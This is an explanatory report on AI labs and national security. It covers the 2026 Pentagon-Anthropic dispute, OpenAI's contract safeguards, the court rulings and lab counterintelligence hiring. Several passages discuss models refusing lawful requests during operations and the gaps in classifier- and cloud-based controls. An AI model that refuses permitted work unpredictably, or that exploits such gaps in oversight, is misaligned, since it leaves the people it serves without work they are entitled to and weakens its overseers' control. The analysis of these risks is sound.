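The better argument for a financial motive is how much the labs could earn from government contracts in the future. Brookings found that the money federal agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, while the contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. (Brookings gives the first increase as 966%, but its dollar figures imply about 1,900%.) The Defense Department accounts for almost all of the potential value and 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*.

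Even that market may be worth less to a lab than it appears. If OpenAI won 5% of the $7.2 billion committed, it would receive $360 million, or 0.7% of a year's revenue at the late 2026 rate. Five percent of the potential value would be $4.6 billion, but over several years, and only if agencies exercised every option. A lot of the money also goes to professional and technical services, so firms that install and adapt AI probably get much of it.

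But an early contract also lets the labs learn about military problems from Pentagon briefings and gives their staff experience on secret networks. HigherGov lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as competed, so a successful prototype could move straight to production. OpenAI's sale of ChatGPT to whole agencies for a dollar in 2025 suggests that it wanted these advantages more than immediate revenue.

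The strategic explanation's weakness is that people could use it to justify almost any unprofitable deal. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office now runs until June 15, 2027. If the Pentagon has still obligated only about $2 million by then, and no production contract has followed, it will be harder to argue that OpenAI took the deal to secure a place in a large future market.

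## The 2026 dispute over limits on military use

In late 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over what the military could do with Claude, which it was already using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes," with no further limits set by the company. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

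Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dealt mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also came from Silicon Valley, where he had been an Uber executive. Amodei's illness in December slowed the talks, and Michael wrote to him on January 14 to check in, as Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) recount in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*.

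By then, Anthropic had alarmed the Pentagon by asking Palantir whether US forces had used its AI in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's ruler, in early January. Anthropic has described this as a routine question, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access to the AI. Michael later said on a podcast that he had imagined a guardrail or a refusal stopping the software during the next such raid and putting troops at risk. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that when Michael raised this with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

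Michael's worry was reasonable, since no commander wants to discover in the middle of an operation that a model will refuse a task. But a written limit known in advance is less likely to cause that surprise than a model that refuses unpredictably. Finding more suppliers would also reduce the risk, and Michael was soon doing that.

### What the law already allowed

The Pentagon maintained that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's limit could still have restricted the military, because an agency can learn a great deal about Americans by buying their location records and browsing histories from commercial data brokers, which the Pentagon doesn't consider illegal. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant,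 with its lawyers' approval. Analysts can't read millions of such records, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

Much of the dispute was about this kind of data. Michael pushed for permission to collect and process it, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times and The Atlantic. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a legally binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, but the Pentagon refused.

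The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons. Anthropic didn't object to them in principle and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but it thought its models weren't ready and might endanger civilians or friendly troops. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, pointed out that a Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons. She thought the Pentagon forced a confrontation partly to show strength, because giving in to Anthropic would have set a precedent for other suppliers. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, though, so a company has good reason to want the same limit in a contract.

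### February 27

On February 24 Hegseth summoned Amodei to the Pentagon for a meeting that lasted less than an hour. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to comply, or he would label it a supply-chain risk to national security. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have forced the company to cooperate, but later dropped the threat.

On Friday morning, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was willing to delete phrases such as "as appropriate," which had qualified the Pentagon's commitments in earlier drafts. By the afternoon, the two sides had still not agreed on bulk data. At 3:47 p.m., President Trump published a post he had prepared before the talks ended. In it, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out.

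The negotiators kept talking even then. Just before the deadline, Michael demanded to speak to Amodei, but Anthropic's executives said Amodei was meeting with his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m. He also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic," as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder reports that the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

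Earlier that week, Sam Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that he told employees at a meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement with the Pentagon was taking shape. Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who lead OpenAI's national security work, also spoke. One of the two said that relations with Anthropic had broken down because Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, including with his blog posts. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for OpenAI's leaders, who feared that AI surveillance could threaten democracy but accepted that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad.

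The two sides had a real disagreement over Americans' data that better relationships would not have resolved. But there is also some evidence that the negotiation failed because of poor relationships, as former officials might naturally think. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex." On March 4, five days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on language, according to a court filing that Axios describes. Almost everyone else involved told Axios that Claude would have become the military's default AI if not for Hegseth and Amodei.

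It's less clear what Anthropic's own former officials did. Axios reports that many people at the company or advising Amodei thought they had been very close to a deal and urged him to quietly revive the talks. It names one adviser, the investor Brad Gerstner, as a possible go-between. Neither Axios nor The Decoder mentions Tarun Chhabra or the former officials on Anthropic's advisory council.

### How OpenAI got the deal

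Altman settled the last details with Michael by phone at about 10 p.m. that Friday, then announced the agreement on X. The New York Times' sources said that Altman had called Michael on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and that the two had a rough framework within a day. Michael, however, said that he had contacted OpenAI because the military needed an alternative to Anthropic. He also brought in xAI and was working on adding Google. He said he wanted all of them on the same terms because "I need redundancy."

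Both accounts could be true if Michael had approached OpenAI earlier and Altman called him once Anthropic was in trouble. Michael has a reason to prefer his version, because it makes him look like a prudent buyer spreading his risks. The Times' sources said he favored Altman, who had been courting the Trump administration.

In a third explanation, the former officials working at OpenAI played a larger part. Burke's investigation for The Lever presents hires such as Joseph Larson, formerly of the Pentagon's AI office, as part of how OpenAI gained access to the Pentagon. But neither account of the phone calls mentions him. Michael needed a second supplier regardless of who worked at OpenAI, and he and Altman had the authority to settle the matter themselves.

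Larson and Mulligan probably had more effect on how quickly the deal could be done. OpenAI had held an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office since June 2025, and the two sides had signed a contract document on February 6. Two executives can agree on a framework in a day, but turning it into terms for classified work is much easier with an existing contract and people who know how to amend it. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon created the opening, and the evidence suggests that the former officials played a modest role by helping OpenAI be ready for it.

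### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes," the phrase that Anthropic had resisted. But OpenAI also announced three red lines, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains how the company would enforce them.

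OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a cloud-only model couldn't power one. OpenAI would also keep control of its "safety stack," the software and rules between the model and the user. This includes classifiers, programs that screen requests and refuse those that appear to cross a red line. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the military, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop."

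Mulligan argued that these measures mattered more than the wording of the contract. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote in a question-and-answer session on X, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. She said Anthropic had to depend on its usage policy because it had reduced or removed some of the usual safeguards in its classified models. Boaz Barak, an alignment and safety researcher at OpenAI, also thought Anthropic had expected too much from a contract.

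She has a point. A lab may never learn that someone on a secret network has broken its rules, but a classifier can block the request immediately, even if the user has never read the contract.

But each measure has a gap. Anthropic had considered the cloud-only approach during its own negotiations and rejected it, because drones can connect to distant data centers and the Pentagon is working to move computing power closer to the battlefield. A model on a server in Virginia can still make decisions about a strike. Keeping models off drones prevents a weapon from using one after it loses its connection, but does much less to limit targeting, which people can do with a model running in a data center. The military was already using Claude to help with targeting in Iran.

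A classifier processes the request but may have no information about where the data came from. A table of phone locations could look much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. Cleared staff could ask about the source, but The Intercept doubted that a few experts could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Altman told staff in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

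OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but after what happened to Anthropic, the company would have to consider how Hegseth might respond.

The safety stack also creates the risk that had troubled Michael, because OpenAI's models can refuse a request. Altman told employees that the government would not force the company to override a refusal. The Pentagon thus accepted from OpenAI something very like the interruption it feared from Anthropic. It may have trusted Altman more. Or it may have cared most about the principle that a supplier must not decide which lawful missions are acceptable, and OpenAI accepted that principle while keeping a practical way to refuse.

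### What the wording permits

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. The text OpenAI published bars the company's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only when a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Shoker also objected to the word "direct," because a model could be part of an autonomous weapon without making the final decision.

OpenAI said the contract locked in the current rules, even if the government later changed them. Mulligan said the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but made the Pentagon name the laws that constrained it. Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, said the published text seemed to bind the Pentagon to existing surveillance law but did not require it to keep its weapons policy, which it could change at any time. He added that nobody could properly judge the protections without seeing the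 whole contract. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the whole contract because the contract covers a classified system.

The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. On March 2, after three days of criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The amendment also bars deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, the issue on which Anthropic's talks had failed. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

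On paper, this was a large improvement, but critics then objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that they were a "get out of jail free card," since an agency could collect Americans' data and call it an accident. Intelligence agencies have long described the data on Americans that they collect while watching foreigners as "incidental," and have argued that collecting it is legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even call it surveillance if analysts used a model to build files on citizens from existing databases. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about definitions still holds.

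Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, saw two possibilities. OpenAI might know that its red lines were fake, or it might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. Either would be bad, and he thought only publishing the contract could settle the question. (The Intercept, which quoted him, is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

When someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that it had "no legal authority to do this." The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described purchases of such data by the Defense Department, among others. In another reply, Mulligan said OpenAI couldn't protect against an agency buying such data. She promised a fuller explanation of the contract's terms, then told a critic she wasn't obligated to share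 its language. She also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

Mulligan had been chief of staff to the Army's top civilian, so people could reasonably expect her to know what the Pentagon does with data. Her mistake therefore did more damage than an engineer's would have. Former officials also disagreed with each other about the contract. Carson and Rozenshtein, who knew the same institutions from the inside, were among its toughest critics.

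### The reaction inside OpenAI

Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter before OpenAI announced its deal, supporting Anthropic's refusal and opposing the threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Altman and OpenAI also opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

The deal itself drew further objections from OpenAI's employees and customers. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at the company, publicly accused it of agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing." Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. The Information reports that Altman, Mulligan and Barak tried to calm employees by explaining the agreement in more detail. Altman later said that he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a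 supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei apologized for an internal note in which he attacked OpenAI's behavior and said the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise."

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got." She objected partly to the speed of the decision, which Altman had by then conceded was rushed.

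In 2018, Google's employees stopped their company from renewing its Project Maven contract. OpenAI's employees won less, as their company amended its contract but kept it. OpenAI made the change within three days, but it was also under pressure from customers, lawyers and the press.

### OpenAI's July principles

On July 8 OpenAI published a five-page set of principles for national security and law enforcement work, including its existing work for the Pentagon. The company said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, had helped to facilitate the process and given his independent judgment. OpenAI also held listening sessions and involved employees from research, safety, policy and the government business. This was the longer deliberation that Kalinowski had wanted, but it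 came four months after the deal.

The principles rule out some uses and leave others to judgment.

| Activity | Ruled out | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at home | "Unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring; retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights | Monitoring that the law authorizes and limits |
| Spying abroad | Gross violations of human rights; evading legal oversight | Other intelligence operations |
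| Decisions about a person's liberty or legal status | Decisions that a system makes or triggers automatically | AI advice to a person who decides |
| Targeting | Systems that remove appropriate human judgment | Systems that automate much of the process, after closer review |
| Autonomous weapons | Attacks without appropriate human authorization and human-set limits | Weapons that choose targets within limits people have set |
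| Offensive operations | War crimes, genocide and other grave abuses | Other offensive operations |

The entry on autonomous weapons is the most important. In February OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In July it wrote that appropriate human judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action." Under the July standard, it is enough for people to make informed decisions in advance about the type of target, where and for how long the system may operate, and the constraints on its use. A drone that searches a set area for enemy tanks for two hours, and attacks them without further human approval, could meet that standard. The February restrictions still apply to the Pentagon contract, and OpenAI regards them as consistent with the principles. But a future contract could follow the looser July wording.

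OpenAI also declined to distinguish between offense and defense. It argued that the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose. That is true in cyber operations, where finding a flaw is the first step to both fixing it and exploiting it, but the argument is weaker for a missile strike. OpenAI's position had also changed considerably in 13 months. In June 2025, one of its officials had said that company policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons.

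Some parts are stricter than a promise to obey the law. OpenAI wrote that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal," because people may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. Reviewers of a targeting system are supposed to ask how close it is to the use of force and whether people can manage it, so a government could fail the review even if it complied with every statute.

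The principles are vaguest about who does the reviewing. OpenAI promised a "set process" and compared it to common law, with each decision setting a precedent for the next. But it didn't name who would decide, give outsiders a role or describe a way to appeal. Common law courts publish their reasons so that others can challenge them, whereas OpenAI promised to share its precedents only within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. The principles don't mention the Safety and Security Committee, on which Paul Nakasone sits and which can halt a release. If Mulligan and Larson's government team, which sells to the Pentagon, has a large say in these reviews, it will help decide what the Pentagon may buy.

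In February, OpenAI told the public that its cloud architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. But in July it accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and gave government overseers the main responsibility for watching high-risk uses. The July position is more realistic about classified work, but it means that outsiders must rely on the government to police itself in the cases they would most like to check.

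### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation on March 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic at an early stage. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

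On August 27 Lin struck down the designation before her and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she called the government's evidence "slim." In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, replied that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses."

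The appeals court agreed with that view on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

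The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. OpenAI has also kept the right to run software that refuses requests. Under this reading of the law, a future defense secretary could designate OpenAI too if its relations with the Pentagon worsened. That gives labs a strong reason to employ people who can maintain good relations with the Pentagon.

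On October 13, Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition. On November 20, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

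### Out of the Pentagon, but not out of government

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump's order allowed. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools that US forces were using in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The deadline passed at the end of August, and on September 11 officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work off Anthropic's tools (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, including in the Maven system (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

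The delay supports Michael's claim that the military had become too dependent on one company. It also weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, since the Pentagon kept using it in a war for seven months after calling it a threat to national security.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its relations with the rest of the government have recovered faster. The administration separately restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but lifted those restrictions after several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration. The next day, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist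 despite Lutnick comments*.

Anthropic kept recruiting former officials during the dispute. James Baker joined in May, when the company was unlikely to sell to his old department. Joel Meyer, who works on the civilian side, has better sales prospects because Lin's ruling blocked the ban that covered his customers.

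## Intelligence and FBI veterans in lab security

OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired former intelligence or law enforcement officers to protect their secrets from foreign spies, thieves and disloyal employees. The Financial Times described these defenses in a November 2026 investigation, which Constantin summarized. The work is also part of AI safety, because anyone who steals a model can run it without its safeguards.

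### What there is to steal

The weights of the newest models are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research institute RAND, cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole such a model could run it for less than a cent per thousand words. The thief would also need computers and the model's basic design, or architecture, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Unreleased models are especially valuable because rivals have had no chance to study them.

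Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and can set off alarms, but an engineer can memorize a good idea and leave with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival that stole the best of these ideas could save years of work.

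Because employees know the methods, they are targets too. Spies may bribe, blackmail or seduce them, or get one of their own people hired.

A rival can also copy a model without stealing anything from inside the lab. OpenAI sped up a security overhaul after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Guards and background checks do little against distillation, because the answers come from a product that anyone can use.

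### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Labs, officials and journalists now use this scale as a shared standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack | Example of a staff measure |
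|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Drills that find careless employees |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one well-placed employee | An insider-threat program |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
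| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Bodyguards or similar protection for key people |

Intelligence experience matters more at the higher levels of RAND's security scale. At level 4, RAND wants a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies before. In 2024, it called level 5 "currently not possible" and thought labs would probably need the national security community's help to reach it.

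The upper levels are also the most disputed. Some of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Critics included two former White House officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the NSC and has studied both companies' security, said they were well below what they needed against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it.

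Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair because an outsider can easily miss controls that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer had reached that standard.

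### The parts of an insider-risk program

Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs at the company. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they were hired, which a background check can't prevent. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that employees with the most sensitive access report any relationship that could expose them to coercion.

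Some security chiefs go further and recommend looking into employees' social ties and finances, and even giving polygraph tests, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. US law bars most private employers from requiring polygraphs.

Another measure is limiting access, since people can't leak what they have never seen. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that while developing its o1 model, OpenAI restricted what code and data teams could share and even what they could discuss with each other. OpenAI also blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and cut some off entirely.

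These limits seem to have been uneven. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. The article also includes OpenAI's reply that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one did not contain model weights. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI guarded its flagship projects much better than the rest.

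Labs have also restricted access to parts of their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces," and keeps its private meeting rooms separate from those visitors can use. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Monitoring is meant to catch people who misuse their access. Software learns how each employee normally behaves and flags sudden changes, such as a researcher copying files from several projects at once. Other programs try to stop sensitive files from leaving the network. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps," in which a lab plants slightly different versions of a secret document. If one leaks, the differences show who had that copy.

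When a researcher triggers an alert by copying a lot of files, an investigator has to find out whether the person is a spy or has an innocent reason, such as changing teams. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* describes someone who can combine door records, device logs, shipping documents and data about employees' communications into a clear finding. The job pays $288,000 to $425,000, and OpenAI accepts candidates from counterintelligence, among other backgrounds.

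OpenAI has raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered up to $500,000, 虎嗅网 reports. The newer job includes interviewing people under investigation and working with law enforcement when necessary. A clearance might let the investigator receive classified warnings about who is targeting the company.

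### What counterintelligence experience adds

Most corporate security teams spend their time on stolen laptops, unauthorized visitors and employees who take files to their next job. They usually learn that a rule has been broken and then look for the person who broke it. Counterintelligence officers try to detect when a foreign intelligence service is recruiting someone, often before that person has done anything wrong.

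In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that spies may first approach a target at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begin by asking for secrets. The warning signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. A log of file downloads would not show any of these signs. By the time a security officer raises the matter, O'Neill says, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen.

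Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and rooms that block radio signals, essential for defending against foreign states. Some cybersecurity experts doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money.

Intelligence veterans may know about attacks that their colleagues from other backgrounds don't. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. But this secrecy also makes it hard for a lab to check the veterans' advice, and people who have worked in secure government facilities may be too ready to recommend building one.

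Exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees can let in even an amateur, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Fixing such weaknesses doesn't require a counterintelligence expert, but a lab that neglected them would be easy to steal from even if it employed many FBI veterans.

### Who the labs have hired

In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas its global head of corporate security. He had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The Financial Times also reported that the company had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

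OpenAI employed an FBI veteran in a similar post before Mahairas. The Org's *Patrick G*, an unofficial profile, describes a former supervisory special agent who ran security at LinkedIn and Twitter and became OpenAI's vice president of corporate security in 2023. If the date is right, OpenAI still banned military use of its models at the time.

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs cited by Ma. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Hiring for these jobs more than doubled at both companies from 2025 to 2026, while both were growing fast overall. Most of the jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. The figures count people by the work they do, so they don't show how many came from intelligence agencies.

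Anthropic has advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer to track the hacking groups that target AI labs and cloud servers, 虎嗅网 reports, while its internal-risk staff conduct sensitive interviews with employees.

Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's chief information security officer in October 2024 after a decade at Palantir, where he had held the same title. Palantir is a contractor, so working there doesn't make him a national security veteran in the sense used here, though he is sometimes grouped with these recruits. heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reports that he took responsibility for the security of OpenAI's models and systems, while Matt Knight remained head of security.

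Stuckey's experience may suit a lab better than a career in government would, because he had protected a technology company that held sensitive government data and still had to ship software. Lazzaro acknowledged that this could be just another hire, but noted that it came as OpenAI was moving toward military work. Both readings are plausible, since someone who has secured a defense contractor can help a lab keep out spies and meet the Pentagon's requirements.

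### What intruders have reached

Four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are public in some detail.

| Incident | What the intruder reached | What the company says stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Breach at OpenAI, 2023 | Internal messages with details of its technologies | Customers' and partners' information |
| Phishing emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Employees' corporate email accounts |
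| Recording device at OpenAI, October 2026 | An executive conference room | Model weights |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | Salary records, meeting notes and internal messages | Model weights, source code and users' conversations |

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 breach in April of that year but did not inform the FBI. Executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A counterintelligence officer would probably have been slower to assume that, because governments also use hackers who appear to work alone. OpenAI's first FBI veteran joined in 2023, but it's unclear whether he arrived before the company decided not to inform the FBI.

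The Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding the recording device. Prosecutors say he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Ifeng. If the charges are true, an ordinary background check might have found nothing, because he could have been approached after he joined.

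Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for such tests. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The agents got in through another company's software, so interviewing and watching Anthropic's own staff would have done little to stop them.

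### The costs

Tighter security may do the most serious harm to researchers from abroad. "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons," Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference, according to ClearanceJobs. A US person is, broadly, a citizen or permanent resident, so the share born abroad is probably higher. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people with clearances or equivalent vetting, such as cleared US persons. Applied strictly, such a rule would exclude about half of OpenAI's researchers from some of its most important work.

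The arrest at OpenAI encouraged broader suspicion. Two days after the Justice Department announced it, the conservative site HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). One arrest isn't enough to estimate the number. Even a good screening method would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. If 1,000 foreign researchers included two spies, a method that caught both but wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 22 people, 20 of them innocent. Screening by nationality would also miss any American who took a bribe.

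The logs that show who copied a file for a foreign government can also identify a whistleblower who gave one to a journalist or regulator. OpenAI fired three researchers after a leak investigation, 虎嗅网 reports. Companies have a right to protect trade secrets, but outsiders usually can't tell whether employees in cases like this were fired for stealing information or for raising a concern.

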